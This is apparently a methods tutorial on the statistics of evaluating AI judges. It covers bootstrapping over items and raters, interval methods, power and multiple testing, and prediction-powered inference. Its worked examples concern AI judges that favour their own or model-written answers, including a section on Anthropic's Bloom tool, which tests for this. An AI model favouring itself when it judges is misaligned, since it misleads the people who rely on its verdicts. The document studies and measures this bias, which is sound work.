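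Drawing raters separately for each item is simpler than drawing one set for all items, but it ignores raters' individual habits. Someone who always prefers the longer answer affects every item they rate, so the bootstrap should add or remove that person's ratings as a group. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* compared the two methods on 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. In a simulated comparison of two models with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the bootstrap drew raters separately for each item and 0.045 when it drew the same raters for all items. For crowd work, where each batch of items is rated by one group of people, the paper's bootstrap draws batches first, then items and raters within them.

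Resampling raters works poorly when there are only two or three. Hesterberg notes that the bootstrap standard error of an average is too small by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*), where *n* is the number of units resampled. This hardly matters for 100 items, but the factor is 0.82 for three raters and 0.71 for two. In a British survey of welfare fraud with two people in each stratum, the bootstrap would have made the standard error 29% too small.

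Redrawing raters can also shift the estimate. If a resample includes one of three raters twice and omits another, the average human score becomes noisier. In the earlier example of regression on human scores, noise in the average of three raters produced a spurious bias of 0.018. Redrawing the raters lowers the average reliability of the human scores from 0.54 to about 0.41, and the bootstrap estimates centre on about 0.024. A percentile interval would therefore exaggerate an error that was already in the estimate. For such regressions, redrawing only the items and correcting for noise within each resample is safer.

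### Fixed or sampled models and prompts

The same choice arises for judges. The bootstrap redraws only the items when the claim is about GPT-4, because the judge is fixed. When the claim is about AI judges in general, the models in the study are a sample too. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes such a claim about a group of models, so it redraws up to 16 models, each with all its results. Models from one family may behave alike, and *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* redraws 11 whole families to test whether a pattern holds across models.

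A study with 5,000 questions and four judges can therefore estimate those judges' biases precisely but provide little evidence about other judges. Resampling the four judges will not give a dependable interval either, for the same reason that resampling three raters does not. It is better to report each judge's result and limit the claim to those judges. Researchers should also hesitate to treat models as a random sample if they were just the most popular ones available.

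Most studies use only one wording of the judge's instructions, so the wording is held fixed and the interval applies only to it. This can be a serious limitation. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* that rewording the prompt changed one small model's accuracy on a sentiment test by up to 50 percentage points. A study that tries several wordings can report the bias for each one or average over them within each resample.

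### The human win rate of 57%

Panickssery and colleagues collected three human votes on each of 100 articles, and GPT-4's summaries won 57% of the 300 votes against GPT-3.5's. Whether this rules out an even split depends on how closely the three votes on an article agree.

If all 300 votes were independent, the standard error would be √(0.57 × 0.43/300), or 2.9 points, and the 95% interval would be 57% ± 5.6 points. To allow for clustering, a researcher can multiply the variance by the design effect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the usual approximation,

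design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1),

where *B* is the number of observations per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Here *B* is 3. Dividing the 300 votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would carry the same information.

The correlations in the table are assumptions.

| Assumed correlation | Implied agreement between two annotators | Design effect | Equivalent independent votes | 95% interval |
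|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 1.0 | 300 | 57% ± 5.6 (51.4% to 62.6%) |
| 0.4 | 71% | 1.8 | 167 | 57% ± 7.5 (49.5% to 64.5%) |
| 1 | 100% | 3.0 | 100 | 57% ± 9.7 (47.3% to 66.7%) |

Only the first interval excludes 50%. The interval starts to include 50% once the correlation exceeds about 0.28, which corresponds to 65% agreement. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% and 66% for chatbot answers, just below and just above this threshold. The 57% is therefore some evidence that people preferred GPT-4's summaries, but it is less conclusive than 300 votes would suggest.

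Agreement between annotators widens the interval, but this is no reason to prefer annotators who disagree, because their errors pull the win rate towards 50%. The table holds the win rate at 57% to show only the effect of agreement on the interval.

A researcher with the original votes would not have to assume a correlation. They could draw 100 articles with replacement, keeping all three votes on each, and the interval would then reflect the actual correlation.

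The annotators' habits may widen the interval further. Each of the 20 annotators cast about 15 of these 300 votes. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 between votes on the same article and 0.05 between one person's votes on different articles. The design effect is then 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.05 × 14, or 2.5, and the interval is 57% ± 8.9 points. The smaller correlation adds almost as much to the design effect as the larger one because each vote shares an annotator with about 14 other votes but an article with only 2.

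Redrawing articles and people separately would overstate the uncertainty in this case. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) reports McCullagh's proof that no exact bootstrap exists for such crossed data. He also found that separate redrawing slightly overestimates the variance. The excess is larger when each person has rated only a few of the items. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) puts that excess at about twice the variance from a bootstrap that ignores clustering. In the example, this would raise the design effect from 2.5 to 4.5 and widen the interval to ±11.9 points. The paper's remedy is to run both bootstraps and subtract twice the smaller variance from the larger.

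### Percentile, BCa and studentised intervals

The procedure above gives a percentile interval. Two alternatives try to correct for asymmetry.

The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses the same resamples but different percentiles. It needs two numbers. The first, *z*₀, depends on the share of bootstrap estimates that fall below the original estimate, and is zero if half of them do. The second, *a*, measures how lopsided the individual items' influence on the result is, and comes from recomputing the estimate with each item left out in turn. The interval then replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with

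Φ(*z*₀ + (*z*₀ + *z*)/(1 − *a*(*z*₀ + *z*))),

where *z* is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a percentile. If both numbers are zero, the result is the ordinary percentile interval. In the ten-item example both are about 0.04, which moves the two percentiles to 4.0 and 98.6.

The studentised interval, or bootstrap-*t*, also estimates a standard error in each resample. For every resample the researcher computes

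*t*\* = (resample's estimate − original estimate)/(resample's standard error),

and finds the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these values. The interval runs from the original estimate minus the upper percentile times the original standard error, to the original estimate minus the lower percentile times that standard error. It allows for the fact that an unusual sample can distort the standard error as well as the estimate.

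If there is no formula for the extra standard errors, each of the 10,000 resamples needs its own smaller bootstrap, which can take a lot of computation. The method can also fail when a resample has no variation, for instance because the judge and the people agree on every item in it. The standard error is then zero, and *t*\* may be infinite. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) shows that with only two observations, the usual version always gives an infinitely wide interval if the observations differ.

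The methods give quite different intervals on the ten invented items. The last row uses a formula from Hesterberg that corrects for skewness. In one of his examples, it gave an interval close to the studentised one.

| Method | 95% interval for the surplus (points) |
|---|---|
| Percentile | −2 to 45 |
| BCa | 0 to 48 |
| Ordinary *t* formula | −9 to 49 |
| Skewness-adjusted *t* formula | −4 to 53 |

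None of these intervals is dependable with so few items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The methods agree more closely when the sample is large and the results are roughly symmetrical. They still differed on Hesterberg's sample of 1,664 heavily skewed repair times from a telephone company, where the percentile interval extended from 0.68 below the average to 0.72 above it, and the studentised interval from 0.65 below to 0.76 above.

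For a win-rate surplus based on several hundred items, the choice of interval therefore matters little. It matters more for ratios and for rates close to 0% or 100%, where the estimate can vary further in one direction than the other. One of Hesterberg's examples is a disease about 2.1 times as common in one group as in another. An ordinary interval for the ratio was 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1 (no difference). Applied to the logarithm of the ratio, the same method gave an interval equivalent to 1.25 to 3.51, which excludes 1. The percentile interval was 1.31 to 3.70 either way. A researcher who divides a judge's leniency towards its own answers by its leniency towards others', as Pombal and colleagues do, would face the same choice between the ratio and its logarithm.

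### When a formula is enough

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for most evaluations, unless the sampling or the estimate is complicated. For the win-rate surplus, a researcher can subtract the human rate from the judge's rate on each item, which gives *n* differences *d*, and use the paired standard error:

SE = √(Σ(*d* − average *d*)²/(*n*(*n* − 1))).

In the ten-item example, this gives 12.6 points. The bootstrap's 12.0 is the same figure multiplied by √(9/10), the small shortfall that Hesterberg describes.

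Miller's clustered standard error allows for verdicts that share an article. It is essentially

SE = √(Σ(sum of the deviations within each article)²)/*n*,

where *n* is now the number of verdicts and a deviation is a verdict minus the overall average. With a win rate of 57%, a vote for GPT-4 deviates by 0.43 and a vote against it by −0.57. If all three annotators of an article choose GPT-4, their deviations add up to 1.29, and the article contributes 1.66 to the sum of squares. Three independent articles with one such vote each would contribute only 0.55. If the annotators split two to one in GPT-4's favour, the deviations nearly cancel and the article contributes 0.08. Agreement therefore raises the standard error and disagreement lowers it, with no need to estimate a correlation separately. When every article has three votes, the researcher can get nearly the same result by averaging the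 votes on each article and applying the ordinary formula to the 100 averages.

Clustering does not always make a large difference. On a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, Miller's clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. On a reading test with about three questions per passage, it was only 1.10 times the ordinary one.

A study with data that are both clustered and paired can apply the clustered formula to the paired differences, as Miller also recommends. The relevant correlation is then between the differences rather than the raw verdicts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates design effects this way for pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For some pairs of closely ranked models, accounting for clustering by subject changed the conclusion about whether the test had enough questions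 to tell them apart.

The bootstrap is more useful when the bias estimate is more than an average of differences, such as a regression that corrects for noisy human scores or a win rate corrected with the judge's error rates on a smaller annotated sample. A formula has to account for the uncertainty of every step, while the bootstrap only has to repeat the steps on each resample. Software can make both options easy. For example, *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes an evaluation system that offers percentile and BCa bootstrap intervals as well as formula intervals.

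Both approaches need a reasonable number of clusters. Anglin simulated a classifier tested on texts by 20 people, with about 30 texts each, and added one artificial person with one success and one failure to stabilise the bootstrap. Resampling people and keeping all their texts gave 95% intervals that contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Resampling texts within each chosen person as well raised this to 94.7%, as did a formula adjusted for clustering and the small number of people. With about three texts per person, which is closer to a study with three votes per article, the two-stage bootstrap gave slightly too wide intervals, and keeping each person's texts together worked well.

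### What a bootstrap does not repair

A bootstrap does not fix a biased quality reference. Suppose that on item 5 of the invented study, the judge's answer was correct and all three people missed an error in the other answer. If they had voted correctly, the surplus would be 10 points instead of 20. But every resample that contains item 5 also contains their mistake, so the bootstrap estimates still centre on 20.

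A flawed scoring rule has the same effect. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, but a program marked only the first character of each reply. Accuracy appeared to fall by 72 to 88%, and the bootstrap intervals for the fall excluded zero. But the right answer usually appeared later in the reply, and searching for it recovered 94% of the lost accuracy on average. The bootstrap showed that the fall was not due to the choice of questions, but it could not detect the faulty marking.

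The bootstrap also does not make the questions representative. Resamples of news articles contain only news articles, so their spread does not reflect how a judge would treat its own poems, legal advice or computer code. If the sample includes a few of these, a researcher can give them more weight, but the bootstrap cannot add a kind of question that is missing.

Bootstrapping only the chosen prompt's results also does not correct for choosing that prompt after seeing the results. Suppose a researcher tries five prompts on an unbiased judge and reports the one that shows the most self-preference. If each estimate has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the reported bias will average about 6 points. The chance that at least one of the five intervals lies entirely above zero is 12%, compared with 2.5% for a single prompt. Using the same items for every prompt would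 probably make the errors similar and reduce the problem. To avoid it, the researcher can choose the prompt on one set of items and measure the bias on another, or report the results for all five prompts.

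## What a few dozen annotated items can and cannot show

Human verdicts are expensive, so studies of AI judges often collect them for only 30 to 100 items. Suppose people prefer the judge's own answer to a rival's on 24 of 40 items (60%). The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the judge's answers could be slightly worse than the rival's overall, or better on nearly three quarters of items.

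These limits come from the Wilson interval, which suits small samples. For a share *s* of *n* items it is

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²))/(1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. The formula acts roughly as if the study had four extra items, two in favour of each side, which here moves the centre of the interval from 60% to 59%. The ordinary formula gives almost the same result, 45% to 75%. The two methods differ much more when the share is close to 0% or 100%.

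### The smallest bias a study can detect

Power is the probability that a study of a given size detects an effect of a given size. For the win-rate surplus, it depends on how often the judge and the people disagree, because items on which they agree add nothing to the difference between their rates. If they disagree on a share *d* of *n* items, the standard error of a small surplus is about √(*d*/*n*). The smallest surplus that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is then about

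(1.96 + 0.84) × √(*d*/*n*).

An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. For 80% of estimates to be significant, the true value must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero. The table is based on an assumed disagreement rate of 30% of items.

| Items | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.0 | 28 |
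| 40 | 8.7 | 24 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 300 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 5 |

The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is doubtful for so few disagreements. An exact test avoids it by calculating how often a fair coin would split the disagreements at least as unevenly. With that test, the power in the first two rows is 83% and 79%, so the approximation is adequate. With 12 disagreements among 40 items, at least 10 must go the same way for the exact test to give a significant result.

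Most of the biases in the literature are smaller than 24 points. GPT-4's surplus on Chatbot Arena was 2.3 points, with disagreement on 12% of pairs. A study would need about 1,700 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that surplus. The 100-item human check by Chen and colleagues could reliably detect only errors of about 14 points or more in their AI panel's win rates.

### Intervals that are too narrow

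Some common methods also understate the uncertainty of small samples. Suppose a judge and a human annotator agree on 30 of 30 items. Every bootstrap resample contains 30 agreements, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The ordinary confidence interval formula gives the same result, because the estimated standard error is zero. Yet a judge that agreed with people only 90% of the time would get a perfect score in about 4% of samples of 30.

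The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced the data. Its lower end here is 88.4%, the rate at which 30 agreements in a row would have a probability of 2.5%. The table compares this interval with the alternatives.

| Method | 95% interval for 30 of 30 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary formula or percentile bootstrap | 100% to 100% |
| Exact | 88.4% to 100% |
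| Wilson | 88.6% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| Bootstrap with one added agreement and one added disagreement | 90.6% to 100% |

The Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which rates are plausible, updates it with the data and takes the middle 95% of the result. The last method, which Anglin proposed, adds invented items called pseudo-counts to the data before resampling. Because some resamples then include the invented disagreement, the interval can no longer shrink to a point.

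Simulations can test such methods because the researcher sets the true value and can measure the share of intervals that contain it, called the method's coverage. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true accuracies, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions).

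In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, 95% intervals from the ordinary formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, even with 10,000 resamples. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every sample size, while exact intervals were wider than necessary. When the simulation had two models answer the same questions, which resembles comparing a judge with a person, only the Bayesian methods performed well in small samples.

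These tests favoured the Bayesian intervals. For a single model, the intervals were based on the prior assumption that all accuracies were equally likely. The simulation drew accuracies in the same way, so the intervals' average coverage had to be right. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies differently, Bayesian coverage generally remained at least as good as the ordinary formula's.

Anglin kept the true rate fixed, which shows the failures more clearly. With a true rate of 95% and 20 items, the intervals from the ordinary formula and the percentile bootstrap both contained the true rate 66% of the time. With 10 items, the formula's intervals contained it 40% of the time and the bootstrap's 38%. The cause is the same as in the example of 30 agreements. When a sample has a perfect score, the interval shrinks to 100% and misses the true rate. A true rate of 95% produces a perfect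 score in 36% of samples of 20 and 60% of samples of 10.

The BCa interval improved on the percentile bootstrap, but its coverage was still too low with fewer than 75 items at this rate. The Wilson, exact, pseudo-count bootstrap and Agresti-Coull intervals all did much better, and the lowest coverage of any Wilson interval was 89%. The Agresti-Coull interval adds two successes and two failures and then applies the ordinary formula. Anglin prefers it for its simplicity, and recommends the pseudo-count bootstrap for measures that have no formula.

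None of these corrections accounts for clustering. In Anglin's simulation with about 30 texts per person, an Agresti-Coull interval that treated all the texts as independent contained the true rate, 90%, only about 65% of the time.

Anglin tested percentages and F1 scores, but not differences between a judge and a person. For a surplus, a researcher could add two invented items, one on which only the judge prefers the judge's answer and one on which only the person prefers it. Bowyer and colleagues tested their paired Bayesian method on this kind of data, which gives it an advantage.

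### Subsets that shrink

The number of annotated items can overstate the sample size, because some measures of bias use only a fraction of them. The harmful self-preference rate uses only the items on which people prefer the other answer. If the judge's answers are better 88% of the time, as GPT-4's roughly were on Chatbot Arena, a study with 45 items would have about five or six it could use. By chance, about one such study in twelve would have two or fewer.

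If the judge picks its own answer on three of five such items, the harmful rate is 60%, with a Wilson interval from 23% to 88%. Even if it did so on all five, the exact interval would start at 48%, so we could not rule out a judge that flipped a coin. The equal-opportunity gap has the same weakness, because one of the two rates it compares comes from those five items.

To estimate a harmful rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, a researcher needs about 92 items that the judge's answer lost. If the judge's answer wins 88% of the time, finding that many losses requires annotating about 770 pairs. Using a stronger rival would reduce the number of pairs needed, but the result would then describe how the judge behaves against that rival.

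Roytburg and colleagues ran into this problem on MATH500. Their matched-answer test needs questions that the judge got wrong, and strong models get few of the 500 questions wrong. The table shows the difference between the probability each judge gave to its own wrong answers and the probability it gave to other models' wrong answers. The intervals are reconstructed from the published p-values.

| Judge | Items | Difference (points) | One-sided p-value | Implied 95% interval |
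|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 9.4 | 0.051 | −2 to 21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28 | −2.8 | 0.707 | −13 to 8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24 | 12.4 | 0.019 | 1 to 24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 20.0 | 0.00037 | 10 to 30 |

The 7B and 32B models have almost the same estimate and interval, but only the 32B model's result counts as significant. This does not show that only the 32B model favours itself. The 14B model's interval overlaps with both.

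Dividing the data further makes the estimates even less stable. When Roytburg and colleagues split the 72B model's results by rival, the difference ranged from 5 points against Mistral 7B to 39 against GPT-3.5, and with so few items much of that range could be chance. The best support for the overall 20-point difference on MATH500 is that the same judge had a 19-point difference on 50 MMLU questions.

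### Why significant results exaggerate

Suppose a judge has a true bias of 5 points and disagrees with people on 30% of items. With 40 items, the standard error is 8.7 points and the power is 9%, so about 10 out of 11 such studies would find nothing significant. A significant estimate must be at least 17 points in either direction, more than three times the true bias. Significant estimates would average about 21 points in size, and about one in 16 of them would point the wrong way, making the judge look biased against itself.

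Even if each study is sound and its estimate is correct on average, readers will see a bias four times too large if researchers publish or emphasise only the significant results. With 1,000 items, the power is 82% and the average significant estimate is 5.5 points, so the exaggeration nearly disappears.

Choosing the best of several options has a similar effect. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) tested a program that converts written survey answers into ratings from 1 to 5. Of several versions compared on 17 pilot answers, the best gave the expected rating 88% of the time. On 69 answers, the figure fell to between 65% and 67%.

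The pilot's 15 correct answers out of 17 have a Wilson interval from 66% to 97%, so the later result is at the lower end of that interval. Choosing the version using the same 17 answers probably made the pilot figure too high. The larger test also covered eight subject areas instead of three, and accuracy across the eight ranged from 33% to 90%.

### Null results and repeated tests

A non-significant result does not show that a judge is fair. Suppose a judge and a person disagree on 12 of 40 items, and the judge picks its own answer on 8 of those 12. The surplus is 10 points, with an interval from −7 to 27. The data are compatible with no bias, but also with a bias of 25 points, which would make most leaderboards useless.

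Showing that a judge is fair requires a different test. The researcher decides what size of bias is too small to matter, say 5 points, and checks whether the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. If a judge is perfectly fair but disagrees with people on 30% of items, a study needs human verdicts on about 1,260 items to have an 80% chance of passing this test. That is far more than it takes to show that a judge is very biased.

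Testing many judges creates the opposite problem. Each test of a fair judge has a 5% chance of a false finding, so if a study tests *m* fair judges independently, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95^*m*.

If no judge is biased and each is tested independently at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 43% for 11 judges and 64% for 20. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

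Roytburg and colleagues found significant results in 27 of their 51 combinations of a judge and a task. If no judge favoured itself, chance would produce two or three. Correcting for 51 tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.001, and at least 18 of the 27 results still pass, so multiple testing cannot explain the general finding. It does weaken some individual results, including Qwen2.5-32B's on MATH500, which is based on 24 items. Of the 11 judges on MATH500, only Qwen2.5-72B passes even the milder threshold for 11 tests.

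The correction makes bias even harder to detect in a small sample. With 40 items and 11 judges, a particular judge's surplus would have to be about 32 points, rather than 24 without the correction, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting that judge's bias.

### Human choices between product descriptions

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested whether models prefer things that a model has described. They gave models two descriptions of the same product, or two abstracts of the same scientific paper, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models had to choose which product to buy or which paper to include in a literature review. Research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written each text, but they could also say they had no preference.

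The table gives the human counts and the rate at which each model chose its own text. The human share leaves out the "no preference" answers, because the models had to choose.

| Text | Model's text / person's text / no preference | Human share for the model's text (95% interval) | Model's rate of choosing its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, products | 94 / 185 / 42 | 34% (28% to 39%) | 74% |
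| GPT-4, products | 59 / 138 / 17 | 30% (24% to 37%) | 88% |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 114 / 100 / 35 | 53% (47% to 60%) | 52% |
| GPT-4, papers | 167 / 88 / 24 | 65% (59% to 71%) | 77% |

Laurito and colleagues calculated the human shares differently, counting "no preference" as a choice against the model. This lowers the shares by 2 to 7 points and makes the models look more biased. For GPT-3.5's paper abstracts, it turns a deficit of 1 point into a surplus of 6.

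The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because they treat every choice as independent. People made 255 clear choices about GPT-4's abstracts, but there were only 100 papers, and each assistant judged several pairs. If clustering tripled the variance, the interval for the human share for GPT-4's abstracts would run from about 55% to 76%, ending just below GPT-4's own 77%. Since GPT-4's rate has sampling error too, the difference for papers could be due to chance.

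The product result is much more reliable. With the same allowance for clustering, the human share for GPT-4's descriptions would lie between about 19% and 41%, far below 88%. A few hundred human choices are more than enough to detect a difference of 58 points. Laurito and colleagues likewise find discrimination in the product experiment but call the paper experiment inconclusive, and they describe their human baseline as small and not definitive.

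The published version, *AI–AI bias* by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), adds film summaries and concludes that models on average chose model-written items more often than people did. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) respond to the possible objection that the human-written texts were poor, pointing out that professionals often write product descriptions and that researchers put considerable effort into their abstracts.

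A model that prefers model-written text may favour other models' prose as much as its own, so the preference is not necessarily self-preference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the published experiments to separate the two. Five models had written the texts, and the same five had chosen between these and the human versions. For products, every model chose GPT-4's descriptions in 77% to 95% of cases, while people chose them in 36%.

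Żatuchin then estimated how much more often a model chose its own text than would be expected from the text's general appeal and the model's general liking for model-written text. The average excess was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. He also calculated that the design had an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 3.4 points, a calculation that few studies with null results include. The result is therefore good evidence against an average excess above about 5 points, but little evidence for or against one of 2 or 3.

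The study collected 21,828 valid choices, but only five models took part. In a regression that treated each choice as a separate observation, the premium was 3.9 standard errors from zero and looked highly significant. But the results for each pairing of writer and chooser varied about four times as much as chance variation in individual choices would predict. Żatuchin therefore recalculated the premium for all 120 possible ways of matching the five models to the texts. About 14% of these gave a premium at least as large as the actual one.

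More choices would not have helped much. For a similar design with one dataset, five models and 200 choices per pairing, Żatuchin estimates the power to detect a 5-point premium at 66%. Raising the number of choices to 3,000 per pairing increases the power to 85%, but using eight models with 200 choices per pairing also increases it to 85%.

### Ninety verdicts on résumé summaries

Xu and colleagues combined a large experiment with a small human check. They had models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés written before AI writing tools became common. For each of six comparisons in the human check, three online workers judged 30 pairs each, giving 90 verdicts.

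Whether this is a sample of 90 depends on how many different pairs the workers saw and how Xu and colleagues combined the verdicts. The published interval for Llama against GPT-4o extends about 35 points either way. If people preferred each model's summary equally often, 90 independent pairs would give an interval of at most about 21 points either way, while 30 pairs would give up to 36. The published width is therefore what one would expect if the three workers had judged the same 30 pairs, although a very uneven split in their preferences could also explain it.

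With 30 pairs, a gap had to be about 50 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This explains why none of the gaps between models was significant, and those results are almost no evidence either way on whether the models favour themselves over one another.

A sample of this size is more useful for the comparison with human-written summaries. Xu and colleagues report that the larger models favoured their own summaries in this comparison by more than 65 points after controls for quality. Even 30 pairs are usually enough to detect a bias that large, unless people almost always prefer the same side. If people preferred the model's summary in 80% of the pairs, only six would be left for testing how the model judges when the human version is better.

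Xu and colleagues' regression covers the full set of résumés and has far less sampling error than the human annotation, which covers very few pairs. But the regression measures quality through features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, which is a weaker measure than human annotation.

### Forty transcripts in Bloom

Bloom is a tool from Anthropic that tests models for unwanted behaviour. One model invents scenarios and runs them on the model under test, and an AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. One such behaviour is self-preferential bias, where a model favours itself in a decision in which one of the options is connected to it. To check the judge, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those that 11 models gave as judges.

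Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, the highest of the 11, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A standard approximation for rank correlations gives 95% intervals of about 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus and 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet. Forty transcripts are therefore enough to show that Opus broadly agrees with people about which transcripts are worse.

A few dozen annotated items are barely enough to show that Opus is the better judge. The two models' correlations with the human scores, 0.86 and 0.75, have overlapping intervals, but the difference could still be significant because both models scored the same transcripts. It depends on how closely the models agree with each other. If their scores had a correlation of 0.85 with each other, the difference would be significant, but at 0.75 it would not. Opus was also the best of 11 candidates, so its correlation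 with the human scores is probably somewhat inflated. Gupta and colleagues add that they had refined the judging prompts by looking at these two models' mistakes.

The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, or about three each. Even if the judge classified all three transcripts for one behaviour correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would extend down to 29%. The overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that the judge can recognise self-preferential bias specifically. Gupta and colleagues also asked the judge for repeated scores in a separate consistency test, but this measures how much the judge's scores vary and adds no human annotations.

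A correlation between Opus's scores and human scores also cannot reveal favouritism towards a family of models. Opus scored transcripts from 16 models, including other Claude models. If it scored every Claude transcript one point too low, its ranking of the transcripts might hardly change, but Claude models would look better behaved than they are. A researcher could test for this by comparing the gap between Opus's scores and human scores on Claude transcripts with the same gap on other models' transcripts. With 20 transcripts in each group and a standard deviation of 2 points in those gaps, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 points or more on the ten-point scale.

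## Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

A few dozen human verdicts leave a wide margin of error. An AI model can label thousands of pairs cheaply, but its labels may be biased. A study can combine the two by having people check a random sample of the model's labels, then using the errors they find to correct the average of all the model's labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

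The best-known method of this kind is prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge has compared its own answers with a rival's on *N* pairs. An outside model labels the same pairs, and people label *n* of them, chosen at random. Each label is 1 if it favours the judge's own answer and 0 if it favours the rival's. The estimated human win rate is

mean model label on all *N* pairs + mean of (human label − model label) on the *n* annotated pairs.

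Subtracting this estimate from the judge's own win rate gives the win-rate surplus. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show, the estimate is right on average at any sample size, even if the outside model judges poorly, because the second term removes the model's average error. Its variance is

Var(model)/*N* + Var(human − model)/*n*,

so with thousands of machine labels, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the annotated pairs.

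In a hypothetical study of 2,000 pairs, the judge picks its own answer in 64% and the outside model picks the judge's answer in 58%. People annotate 40 of the pairs.

| | Model prefers the judge's answer | Model prefers the rival's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer the judge's answer | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| People prefer the rival's answer | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The model picks the judge's answer in 25 of the 40 pairs and people pick it in 22, so the model's labels overstate the answer's win rate by 7.5 percentage points. The estimated human win rate is 58 − 7.5 = 50.5%, and the surplus is 13.5 points.

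The standard error of that win rate is 8.3 points. The 40 human verdicts alone give a win rate of 55% with a standard error of 7.9 points, so adding the 2,000 machine labels made the estimate slightly less precise. People and the model disagree so often that the difference between their labels varies more than the human labels do. When both win rates are near 50%, the basic method helps only if the correlation *r* between human and model labels is above 0.5, and here it is 0.44.

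A weighted version called PPI++ relies less on a weak model. It starts from the human mean and adds only part of the model's information:

human mean + *λ* × (model's mean on all *N* pairs − model's mean on the *n* annotated pairs).

Setting the weight *λ* to 0 leaves out the model labels, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. In the example, the best weight is 0.44, which is the covariance of the human and model labels divided by (1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(model). With this weight, the estimated human win rate is 55 + 0.44 × (58 − 62.5) = 53%, with a standard error of 7.1 points. The surplus is 11 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 25.

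When *N* is much larger than *n*, the best weight makes *n* human labels as informative as *n*/(1 − *r*²) human labels would be on their own.

| Correlation between human and model labels | What 40 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 53 |
| 0.7 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 111 |
| 0.9 | 211 |

On chatbot answers, current models seem to belong near the top of this table. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences. If people and the model each prefer the first answer half the time, that agreement implies a correlation of 0.37, and 40 human labels combined with many machine labels give the same precision as 46 human labels alone.

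Chen, Lu and colleagues tried the methods on votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as outside models. They treated 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per rival, as the human sample. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 35 to 44 points wide with the basic method and 27 to 30 with the weighted one. An ordinary 90% interval from the same number of human votes alone would be 23 to 26 points wide, so adding machine labels seems not to have narrowed the intervals.

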